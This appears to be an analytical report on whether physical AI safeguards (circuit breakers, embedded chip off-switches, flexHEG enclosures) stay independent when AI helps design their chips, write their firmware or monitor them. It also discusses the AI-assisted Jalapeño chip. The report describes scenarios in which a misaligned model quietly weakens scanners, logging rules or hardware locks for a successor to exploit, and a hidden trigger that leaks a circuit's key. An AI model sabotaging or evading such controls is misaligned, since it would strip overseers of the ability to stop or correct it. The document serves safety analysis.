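# How AI-Designed Chips, Firmware and Data-Centre Operations Can Undermine Physical Safeguards on AI

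## What makes a physical safeguard independent of the AI it limits

A physical safeguard is a limit on an AI system that hardware, power, cabling or a locked mechanism enforces, whatever the model does. Examples are a circuit breaker that cuts the current to a row of servers, a lock inside a chip that stops it computing without permission, and an alarm that trips when someone opens a sealed cabinet. Most other protections work on the model's behaviour. Developers train it to refuse certain requests and accept correction, but that training may not hold in situations it did not cover. Physical safeguards attract interest because they do not depend on that training. But someone has to design, program and run them and read their signals, and AI systems are doing a growing share of this work, from designing chips to writing firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and controls its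 hardware) to running data centres. If AI helps build a safeguard, it is no longer obvious that the safeguard is independent of the AI it limits.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), on how to confine an artificial general intelligence, already noted that some commentators took comfort in how easily hardware can be powered down, and described containment as essentially the problem of making this work. Later designs are more elaborate. *Guillotine* (2025) describes a hypervisor (the software layer that keeps programs on a shared machine apart) for AIs that may be hostile, backed up by electromechanical systems that can disconnect network cables or, at the extreme, by flooding the data centre. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would put thousands of small security blocks into every AI chip.

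In this report, a physical safeguard is independent of the AI it limits if a failure in the model's training would not make the safeguard fail too. Opening a circuit breaker cuts power to the processors whatever the model has learned, even if its training went so badly wrong that it behaves well only when tested. An on-chip lock likewise checks for permission in circuitry separate from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Independent safeguards can still fail for other reasons, such as a breaker welding shut or a design flaw in a lock.

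People who build the hardware make the same case but are less confident that it already holds. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in September 2025 that safety "has to be built into the hardware", according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. He said that safety work in software assumes that the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug. He called the models "really devious" and wanted to make sure that they could be shut off.

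### The argument

The worry about AI-built barriers goes in five steps.

1. No single safeguard is good enough, so developers stack several. The stack beats its best layer only to the extent that the layers fail from separate causes.
2. A physical safeguard earns its place in the stack because its causes of failure look separate from those of the model's training.
3. AI systems now take part in designing, programming, running and watching the hardware on which physical safeguards depend.
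4. So one fault in an AI system, or one hostile system, can reach both the model's own restraints and the barrier around it.
5. Where that happens the barrier adds less protection than its diagram suggests. The diagram will not show the link, because the link lies in how people and machines made, updated or read the barrier. Such a link is a hidden dependence.

The idea that safeguards should be layered is close to consensus. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, describes this approach, known as defence in depth, as a way to keep harm preventable even if one layer fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. One technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail independently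 with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion. If the same ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique.

The fourth step is a claim about what can happen, and most of the difficulty is in finding out how often it does. No author appears to state all five steps for chips and breakers; the version above combines parts from different people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) comes closest. In it, outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. The reviewers identify "circularity" as a central risk, meaning that the company uses AI to build, evaluate and interpret the safety systems meant to constrain AI. Their examples concern code, cloud infrastructure and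 robots. They had little contact with the company and brainstormed the scenarios, so these are possibilities, not findings about what happens inside Google.

### Common causes, and what they cost

Engineers in older industries call this risk a common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures by Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines it as the failure of two or more items within a specified time from a single shared cause. The lectures divide that cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. For example, a vessel may have two pressure sensors so that one can back up the other. If solids plug the pipe tap that both use, or if a technician miscalibrates both, neither detects high pressure.

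Rausand notes that looking for coupling factors is the same as looking for similarities, and his list includes shared design, software, installation staff, maintenance staff and procedures. A single AI model can account for several of these at once, for example if it drafted the circuit, wrote the firmware and took over night-time operations.

Identical copies of a safeguard do not protect against design faults, because every copy has the same fault. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) uses "redundancy" for replication in identical copies, which works against random wear. It uses "diversity" for deliberate difference, which engineers need against design faults. Designers can seek diversity in three ways. Separation keeps common influences away from the subsystems, for example by using separate power supplies or development teams that do not communicate.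 Forced diversity accepts that some influences are common and makes the subsystems respond to them differently, for example by requiring different algorithms. Tailored diversity also makes each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get through the others. None of these methods guarantees independence. In experiments the paper cites, programs written by separate teams still tended to fail together, though systems that combined several versions were on average much more reliable than single versions.

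Thousands of security blocks in chips protect against an attacker who has to disable them one at a time, but blocks with the same design have the same flaws. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends using different designs, so that an adversary who defeats one can attack only a fraction of all chips.

To put a number on the cost of a shared cause, engineers most often use the beta-factor model. It divides an item's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that strikes every item in the group. Beta (β) is the shared fraction. If each of two safeguards fails on a demand with probability *q*, then, to a close approximation,

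probability that both fail = β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)²

If two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the probability of a shared failure is 0.001 and the probability of two separate failures coinciding is 0.000081. Both safeguards then fail together about once in 925 demands, roughly eleven times as often as if they were independent.

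| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both safeguards fail once in | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 demands | 1 × |
| 1% | 5,050 | 2 × |
| 5% | 1,694 | 5.9 × |
| 10% | 925 | 10.8 × |
| 100% | 100 | 100 × |

Nearly all of the risk in the 10% row comes from the shared term, so more reliable parts reduce it much less than they would if the safeguards were independent. If both safeguards were ten times more reliable, they would fail together about once in 9,900 demands with β still at 10%, compared with once in a million if they were independent. Adding a third safeguard of the original quality instead would barely help, changing the joint failure rate from once in 925 demands to about once in 1,000.

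The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, gives β values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic that makes a decision, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements, the parts that carry the decision out. A breaker is a final element, so 10% is at the top of its range. The checklist covers physical separation, differences in technology and design, and the use of different maintenance personnel, but Rausand's list of its subjects does not include AI authorship. The model also has known faults. It assumes that a shared cause affects either one item or all of them, and it holds the total failure rate fixed, so lowering β automatically raises the number of independent failures. There is hardly any failure record from which to estimate β for safeguards that AI helped to make, so the table illustrates a mechanism and is not a forecast.

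A breaker and a training method are hardly similar items, either, and the beta-factor model assumes that they are. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a form that fits unlike pairs better. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that a builder makes a certain flaw in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that a checker misses it. Averaged over situations, the chance that a flaw gets past both is

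E[*b*] · E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first part is the value we would get if the builder and the checker failed independently. The covariance is positive when they tend to fail in the same situations. Ghanem expects it to be larger when they share a model, because the model tends not to flag the flaws it tends to write. He also proposes a test that compares how often the checker misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. If the ratio of the two rates is one, the checker is independent of the builder.

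A checker is therefore independent only in relation to a particular builder, and it can be independent of one builder but closely tied to another. Even a human reviewer loses some independence by reading the machine's verdict before forming a view. Ghanem writes about software, and his central claim is that building, defending and testing fail together when one kind of model does all three. He labels this claim a hypothesis.

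### Where AI enters

AI can enter a physical safeguard at four points, and they differ in what an error there does.

Chip design is the earliest stage at which an AI could affect a physical safeguard. OpenAI (2026) says its own models helped design and improve Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running models. A wiring mistake in a finished chip remains for the life of the chip.

Firmware and updates can introduce a fault into a device that was sound when it was bought. The pressure to use AI to write this code may grow, because new hardware needs new security-critical code and faster code saves money. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* asks how strongly companies will want AIs to rewrite the code for their routers, job schedulers, operating-system kernels and the drivers that connect their processors. The essay is "quite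 unsure" how far this will go, but regards a company whose AIs only use the infrastructure as much better placed than one whose AIs write it. Even without AI involved, a single faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024, an incident cited by the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case.

The third point is operation. An AI that controls parts of a working facility, such as its cooling, power or access rules, can change the conditions in which a safeguard has to function, even if the safeguard's design is flawless and its firmware is clean.

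Through monitoring, the last of the four, an AI can defeat a physical barrier without touching it. If a person has to trip a breaker, that person must first learn that there is a reason to. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports on an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a library of AI models. It cites a researcher's view that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor realistically without more AI. If that is right, AI will read the logs, and a breaker in perfect order may go untripped when it is needed because nobody learned of the problem.

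### How much the two sides share

The phrase "AI took part" covers very different situations. Ghanem treats sharing as a matter of degree and lists six dimensions of it, from training data to the standard used for a check. For physical safeguards, a simpler scale of five degrees is enough, running from the closest link to the loosest. "The constrained model" means the model that the safeguard limits.

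1. The same running system. The constrained model, while it runs, also operates or watches the safeguard, and can act on it directly.
2. The same weights. Another copy of the constrained model does the work, perhaps months earlier and on another machine. It has the same blind spots and, if the model has hidden aims, probably the same aims.
3. The same model family or training data. The two models are relatives: one is a successor of the other, or both descend from a common base or learned from much the same text.
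4. The same tools or supplier. The models may be unrelated, but one design program, one agent framework or one vendor stands behind both sides.
5. Merely "some AI". Nothing connects the two sides except that an AI system worked on each.

Measurements suggest that the risk of shared error does not fall steeply and steadily from the top of this list to the bottom. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. On its first data set, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at about 0.91, and those from different models at 0.59, so correlation does drop when models no longer share the same weights. The middle of the list is uncertain, because that study found models of one family not distinguishably more correlated than others, whereas *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found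 substantially higher correlation among models that share a developer or a base architecture.

Using another company's model as a check provides less independence than it may seem to, because models from different companies make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models grow more capable.

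These studies all used questions with known answers, and none measured flaws in circuits or firmware, where test benches, compilers and other fixed tools catch some of a model's mistakes. Their figures should therefore not be used as values of β in the beta-factor formula.

### Error and sabotage

So far the shared cause has been a mistake. It might also be deliberate, and the two cases need different defences.

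The review of DeepMind's safety case distinguishes deliberate sabotage by an AI from gradual loss of human oversight. In the sabotage scenarios, a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, slightly weakens internal tools while doing routine work on them: it adds a search pattern that makes a code scanner skip certain files, an exception to the logging rules, or a robot force limit 5–10% above the validated range. Months later, a more capable successor exploits the gap. The reviewers rate the plausibility of these scenarios as low to moderate, but rising. In the other scenario, teams hand over more and more of their work to AI, review it less, and eventually cannot tell when something has gone wrong. The reviewers consider this highly plausible without strong oversight, even with a fully aligned model.

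Wide testing has a fair chance of finding an error, because the error appears whenever the conditions for it arise, but a saboteur can pick conditions that the tests do not include. Two unrelated models may make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbooks, but they would sabotage the same barrier only if each had a reason to or they colluded. Giving the work to another developer's model may therefore do little against error but a good deal against sabotage.

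### What failure statistics leave out

Dung and Mai tried to map the shared causes of failure among safeguards inside the model. They took seven alignment techniques, which are methods of making a model behave as its developers intend, and asked which of seven general failure modes each is prone to. The techniques range from the standard one, training on human ratings, to proposals such as debate between AIs before a human judge. The failure modes include a sudden jump in capabilities, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, and training that generalises to new situations in dangerous ways. They rate 27 of the 49 combinations as vulnerable, 19 as safe and three as unclear. The three techniques that take the fewest resources to apply share five failure modes. Six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

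These are judgements, not experimental results, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Their table and text are sometimes inconsistent. For example, they list iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but concede in the text that it may be prone to both. The broad pattern probably still holds after such corrections, because the common techniques all rely on much the same training process.

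Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails independently of the others can deserve more effort than a more reliable one that fails along with them. A circuit breaker looks like an ideal candidate if the AI it limits has no part in controlling or monitoring it. If the breaker were added to their table as an eighth row, early deception would then seem to be no threat to it, because deceiving the trainers does not hold a contact closed. That entry has to change if the deceptive model, or a copy of it, wrote the breaker's control firmware or reads the alarms that tell an operator to trip it.

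One objection is more serious than any dispute about particular entries. Failure statistics describe accidents, but an intelligent adversary can cause two otherwise unrelated failures at the same time. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, points out that such an adversary can probe every layer and attack the weakest spot in each, so any number of weak layers may require little extra effort from a capable attacker. If a breaker and a chip lock had never failed together in thirty years of records, an estimate of β from those records would be close to zero, yet an attacker who had found a hole in each could still defeat both in the same minute.

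Littlewood and Strigini answered an earlier form of this objection, which held that probability does not apply to attacks because they are deliberate. They reply that "deliberate" describes the mechanism of a failure, and the system's owner still does not know when the next successful attack will come or what it will look like. They argue that probability, understood as strength of belief, is the proper way to handle that uncertainty. This seems right. But they also concede that extrapolating from statistics will be close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments, and a scheming model is more like a hostile government than a crowd of vandals.

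The objection undermines β as an estimate of security, but not independence as an aim. OscarD accepts that layers with little correlation remain useful even if each has only a small chance of stopping the attack. An attacker has to find a hole in every layer, and an attacker that helped build a layer can find or make one far more easily. Points of entry therefore matter more against an adversary than against error, and assessors need to establish what the constrained model and its copies have had access to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that independence must be investigated, not inferred from the number of checks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) says that people must set up and maintain evaluation criteria, monitoring tools and training data independently of the system under evaluation. An engineer can trace with some confidence who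 made and who controls a simple mechanical switch, but doing the same for a lock inside a processor, among billions of transistors that design software placed, takes much more work.

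## Off-switches built into AI chips

A command to switch off a chip may never arrive, because the chip's owner can move it, shield it from radio signals and keep it off the internet. Designers get around this with offline licensing, in which the chip stops by default and runs only while it holds a current permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides this approach into three parts. A licence is a signed digital message that allows a set amount of work, a meter counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and a throttling action slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand scheme, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor.

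The quickest way to add an off-switch is to put a licence check in the chip's existing firmware, but an attacker then has only one check to defeat. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes building thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuitry.

### How the embedded off-switch works

The design scatters small "security blocks" across an AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs large models. Each block does a minor but necessary job, such as adding numbers or sending data packets left or right, and stops working without a licence.

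1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number for one-time use, from a small loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably.
3. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner passes them to an authoriser, for example a regulator.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each nonce with a private key that it keeps to itself. The result is a licence for that nonce.
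5. The block checks the signature with a public key fixed in its wiring. A public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so a thief who scans the chip finds nothing with which to forge a licence.
6. If the licence is genuine and matches the current nonce, the block raises its allowance.
7. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero the block stops.

A block needs roughly 40,000 transistors, most of them for the signature check. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100. Petrie derives these sizes from other engineers' published circuits. He reports no prototype, simulation or trial attack, and supports his security claims with a table of possible attacks and a countermeasure for each.

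The main attacker Petrie considers is a secret private project with about a billion dollars and expert staff, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A harder case is a government that possesses the chips and may have helped design or make them. Either could try to make a block skip the signature check by firing a laser at it or jolting its voltage, or could rewire it with an ion beam. These methods are unreliable, and the attacker has to make them work in thousands of places without damaging the logic beside each block. Petrie argues that his design therefore reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

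### What repetition cannot do

He is right about attacks that go block by block. If a chip has 1,000 blocks and the attacker has a 99% chance of defeating each one without damage, the chance of defeating them all is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. At 90% per block, the chance is negligible.

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the design common to all the blocks contains a flaw that opens every one of them. If *f* is the chance of such a flaw, *p* the chance of defeating one sound block and *n* the number of blocks, then

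probability that all blocks fail = *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*ⁿ

If *f* is 1%, the result is at least 1%, however many blocks the chip has. The flaw would also be in every chip that uses the design, and engineers cannot patch circuitry after manufacture.

Such a flaw could be in the random-number source. Suppose a mistake or a saboteur left the generator able to produce only about a million different nonces. Its output would still look random in a short test. In the main version of the design, the blocks share a public key, and a licence is tied to a nonce rather than to a particular block. The owner could therefore save old licences and reuse them whenever a nonce recurred. A thousand chips with a thousand blocks each, with each block using two licences a day, would collect about two million licences daily, and adding blocks would speed this up. Within three days the owner would hold a licence for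 nearly every possible nonce, and the authoriser could no longer switch the chips off by refusing to sign.

The chips also share a signing key. Anyone who steals it can issue unlimited licences without touching a chip, and an AI agent running the licensing server might not need to steal it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and using different keys for different batches of chips. Joint signing would help against an agent working for one party, but not if every party used a copy of the same agent to approve requests.

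### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The embedded off-switch enforces one fixed rule, that the chip needs a licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious system, called flexHEG, that would check what a chip is computing and could block work that breaks a rule, such as a limit on the total computation used to train a model. The system's two main components are a secure enclosure and a guarantee processor. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works out the engineering.

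The enclosure surrounds the AI chip and its memory. One version has a mesh of fine conductors in its wall. Drilling or cutting changes the mesh's electrical properties and sets off a response, such as erasing secret keys or destroying the chip by discharging capacitors into it. A simpler enclosure only leaves marks for inspectors to find, which may deter an owner who fears getting caught but not one who has openly broken an agreement.

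A guarantee processor inside the enclosure monitors the AI chip. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor. Engineers could add it to existing machines in place of the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster.

The guarantee processor's firmware holds the rules. It accepts an update only if the agreed parties have signed it, and it could stop the chip from working unless the owner installs a new version every three months or so. Forced updates can fix mistakes, which is impossible with hard-wired blocks, but a bad update would also reach every device within the same three months.

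All of this has to be open to audit because the proposal is meant for governments that distrust each other, and none of them would accept a rival's device that they could not inspect. Petrie and Aarne expect openness to be feasible for the guarantee processor because it is smaller and simpler than an AI chip and its maker can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. The only prototype they have mentioned so far measures power use, and they estimate that developing a full system would cost $10 million to $100 million. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford University, which works on similar designs, expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and describes proof-of-concept systems as a later aim.

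### Who would make the parts

Neither proposal settles who would do all the work, but both give some indication.

| | Embedded off-switches | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Author unspecified; chip makers already buy many blocks from outside suppliers | A research team that publishes its design, with separate makers possible for the processor and the enclosure |
| Random numbers | A generator inside each block | A secure generator available to the guarantee processor |
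| Keys | The authoriser, or several parties together, holds the signing key | Agreed parties sign updates; each device holds a secret key of its own |
| Tests | Auditors check the final layout and take sample chips apart | Outside teams attack the system, and inspectors scan random chips |
| AI-made parts | Not discussed | Suggested as a way to write and check software |

Petrie gives power-seeking AI systems as one reason to want an off-switch, but the attackers he lists are all human organisations. The threat scenarios in flexHEG similarly involve companies evading regulation, states cheating on a treaty, and thieves trying to steal a model's weights. Petrie and colleagues treat AI authorship as a help. They suggest that once states had agreed to cooperate, the latest AI coding systems could write the frameworks that verify claims about a chip's work, and other AIs could use at least as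 much computing power to scrutinise the result.

They do not require the writing and checking AIs to be unrelated to each other, or to the models that the chips will limit. Without that requirement, extra computing power may help little. A thousand more reviews by the same model can catch its random slips, but not a kind of flaw that it consistently overlooks. If the model has hidden aims, it may overlook the flaw on purpose.

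FlexHEG comes closest to this worry when Petrie and Aarne warn that governments may help design the devices that will be used to police them, and could plant subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure that gives way to one particular laser attack. They think such weaknesses may be very hard to guard against with confidence. An AI system that drafts the circuit has the same opportunity to plant weaknesses, whether or not it has a motive.

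Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into new accelerators would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI work. By then the model that helped design the hardware would probably be obsolete, and the chips would be limiting its successors. A model is therefore unlikely to design the hardware that limits it, but those successors could still resemble it, or it could sabotage the hardware on a successor's behalf, the kind of sabotage that DeepMind's outside reviewers described.

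AI systems can already do much of the work involved. Cadence and Siemens, two large suppliers of chip-design software, both announced AI agents for design and verification in February 2026 (cited in the references of *Between Spark and Silicon*, 2026). *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) gives an example close to a licence check. In 232 logged experiments, an AI assistant worked on the circuit code for a device that stores keys and performs two standard cryptographic methods, one of which signs messages in a way that should resist quantum computers. The assistant succeeded in 71.6% of the experiments. The finished circuit runs on a reconfigurable chip and matched the standards byte for byte in all six required operations. Protection against attackers who infer a key from signs such as power use was left for future work.

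A byte-for-byte match is good evidence against ordinary mistakes, whoever wrote the code, but poor evidence against a hidden trigger. *VeriChat* (2026) presents a staged example in which an encryption circuit bought from an outside supplier behaves normally until it receives three particular bytes in order, then leaks its secret key through a status light. A random sequence of three bytes has a one in 16.8 million chance of matching, so heavy random testing might find the trigger. Random testing would in practice never find a sixteen-byte trigger. A user with no prior knowledge of the circuit found the three-byte trigger by questioning an AI assistant, so this inspection also depended on AI.

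AI may also write the tests. *Trust, but Validate the Instrument* (2026) describes a way to audit AI-written test plans for circuits using small designs with deliberate faults, including authorisation faults and information leaks. To apply Ghanem's test of independence to a licence block, auditors would also need faults made by the AI that designed the circuit.

### Remedies and their costs

Petrie's cheapest suggestion for varying the blocks is to generate several physical layouts from one description of the block. Designers write that description in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which software turns into a circuit. Different layouts make it harder to tamper with all the blocks in the same way, but every layout inherits the mistakes in the RTL code, including the AI's mistakes if an AI wrote it.

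Blocks that work on different principles offer more protection, and Petrie sketches several. One uses a permanent counter instead of random numbers and needs about 2,000 write-once memory bits for five years of daily licences. Another replaces public-key signatures with a secret key shared by the chip and the authoriser, which an attacker could try to extract from the chip. A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must reveal the 50 bits that the block specifies. After five years of monthly licences, an eavesdropper would know about half the secret and could guess the rest of a licence in roughly a year, at one attempt per second. These variants take up little space on the chip, but engineers have to design, test and audit each one, and some are weaker than the main design.

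The benefit of using different variants depends on who writes them. As in the beta-factor example, if two designs shared even 10% of their flaws, the second would lose most of its benefit. Nobody has measured that fraction for two circuits written by the same AI model.

It also matters whether the variety lies within each chip, as Petrie proposes, or between chips. For example, there might be ten off-switch designs, each with an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If each chip carries one design, and the designs are spread evenly, a total failure is practically impossible, but there is a 9.6% chance that at least a tenth of the chips can be unlocked. If every chip carries all ten, an attacker needs a flaw in each design to unlock even one chip. The first arrangement limits the damage from smuggling, but the second is much better against an AI system that could do great harm with a tenth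 of the chips.

For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne offer three main ways to build trust in the guarantee processor. One is to run its logic on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture. An FPGA's regular structure makes it easier to inspect, and users can load different arrangements of the same logic, so a saboteur at the factory can't be sure where to tamper with the chip. But whoever designs the logic can still make a mistake, and rearranging the logic won't remove it. FPGAs are also generally slower and bulkier than fixed circuits.

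Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying guarantee processors from three manufacturers, giving all three the same instructions and taking a majority vote. This catches a bad chip from one manufacturer, but if the instructions are wrong, all three will produce the same wrong answer. They add that a single compromised processor might be able to sabotage the use of the AI chip. The arrangement needs three processors instead of one, and each should ideally be fast enough to recheck one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest, as a rough guide, that buyers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political support.

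Their remaining suggestion is to publish the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They estimate 2–4 person-years to assess existing processors, 10–40 to design an open one and 2–10 to adapt an enclosure that shows tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists matching a scanned layout to its source code as an open research problem. Even a perfect match would show only that the factory built what the designers wrote, so someone would still have to find any flaw in the source code.

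Auditing a design and developing alternatives to it compete for the same experts. For monitoring devices that two rival states would both rely on, Baker and colleagues recommend identical designs that are as simple as possible and vetted by both sides. Identical designs help build trust, but they give every device the same flaws. A single design may still be the better choice if the audit is good enough. Cutting its chance of a fatal flaw from 1% to 0.1% gives about the same protection as using two unaudited designs that share a tenth of their flaws. If the auditors rely on the same AI model as the designers, the audit is likely to help less, which makes a second design from an unrelated source more valuable.

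### Can rival states trust the same chip?

Many specialists doubt that any of this would satisfy two rival governments with today's supply chain. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features mixed at best, and note that individual researchers on small budgets have broken leading companies' features. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data during computation and anchoring trust in hardware. When a flaw is in the circuitry, fixing it may require replacing the chips, and four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, security features inside AI chips will probably have irreparable flaws that let people bypass them.

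Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, surveyed ways to verify a chip from design through manufacture and found no single technique sufficient. Possible attacks include malicious circuit blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical treatment of individual transistors, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the package. Petrie and colleagues share some of this doubt. The researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG was a device so reliable that no authority would need to know where it was. Petrie and colleagues reject this for early versions, because nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used, and they expect that physical inspections will be necessary.

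Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closest to treating AI itself as the shared cause. They call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" even against ordinary state attackers. They argue that highly capable AI would make it harder still, because mechanisms inside chips take years to replace and attackers would improve much faster. They also warn that a misaligned AI deployed to secure a verification system might sabotage it. They think that designing mechanisms now to withstand superintelligent AI is probably futile. That seems too sweeping for a simple power switch, but it is a fair warning about a lock that has to resist clever attacks for a decade.

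*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that does not need a processor both sides trust. A gateway on the cables between a data centre and the outside world computes a short fingerprint of all the traffic, so that inspectors can later demand the matching records. Each side supplies some of the gateway's processors, and optical splitters, which passively divide a beam of light, let each side observe what the other's equipment sends. To generate random numbers, each side commits to a secret value before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the values was truly random and secret.

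The splitters work the same way whoever wrote the firmware, an independence that is hard to achieve with a lock inside an AI chip. But the gateway only gathers evidence and cannot stop a chip. It depends on guards or sensors to make sure that no other cable or transmitter carries data out of the building, and Cankaya and colleagues have yet to validate it in hardware. They calculate that, in the worst case, an operator could still hide about 40 megabits per second in a model's ordinary answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Separate ownership protects the two governments only from each other. If both used the same AI model to design their processors, the same flaw or hidden aim could be present on both sides of the gateway.

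## OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, designed with help from the models it runs

Neither off-switch proposal specifies who would write the circuit, and an AI model may well write some of it. The best-documented example so far of AI-assisted chip design is Jalapeño, an accelerator for inference (running a trained model) that OpenAI (2026) announced in June with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI's models helped to design the chip and will run on it. Engineering samples were already running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at the time of the announcement. Jalapeño is not a safeguard, but a lock inside an AI chip would go through the same design process, where AI could contribute at the same stages and the same checks would apply.

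### From idea to silicon

Engineers design a chip in stages, and a mistake costs more the later they find it. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. Verification, the search for mistakes before manufacture, often takes more than half the money, because sending a design to be manufactured (a tape-out) can cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

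| Stage | What happens | AI's known part in Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip must do and which units, memories and connections it needs | People kept the main decisions |
| RTL | They describe the circuit's behaviour in code | Models explored implementations and improved arithmetic units |
| Verification | They check that the code does what the architecture requires | Agents ran checks and helped to trace faults |
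| Layout | Software turns the code into logic gates, places them and wires them together | Agents worked on area and timing |
| Tape-out | The finished layout goes to the manufacturer | None disclosed |
| Manufacture | A factory makes the chips | None disclosed |
| Bring-up | Engineers test the first chips in the lab | Models wrote and tuned test software |

### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI said in its June announcement that Jalapeño took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, and credited its models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". In August it gave more detail in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), saying that AI had explored possible implementations, shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, and helped to optimise the arithmetic circuits.

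The nine months cover only part of the project. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip conference, counts them from the first RTL code and dates the architectural concept to late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. That is still very fast for a first chip, though part of the speed came from Broadcom's experience and existing technology.

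At the conference, OpenAI compared some AI-assisted circuits with human baselines. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists improvements of 56% in a multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, 21% in a unit that multiplies and sums 4-bit numbers, and 10% in a 32-bit accumulator. The matrix units, which do most of the chip's arithmetic, became 10% smaller. The 56% is a combined gain in power, performance and area (PPA), which OpenAI did not break down. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI also did not specify the exact manufacturing, voltage and temperature conditions behind its comparisons.

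OpenAI's team made hardware design more like programming. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) describes their use of XLS, an open-source tool that converts something close to ordinary code into Verilog, a standard language for circuits. Engineers could ask a model to analyse, change or write part of the design and then check the result. The team also spawned "hundreds" of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area, according to Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, quoted in Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*. Other AI processes read the logs, worked out what had gone wrong and adjusted the settings of the design tools.

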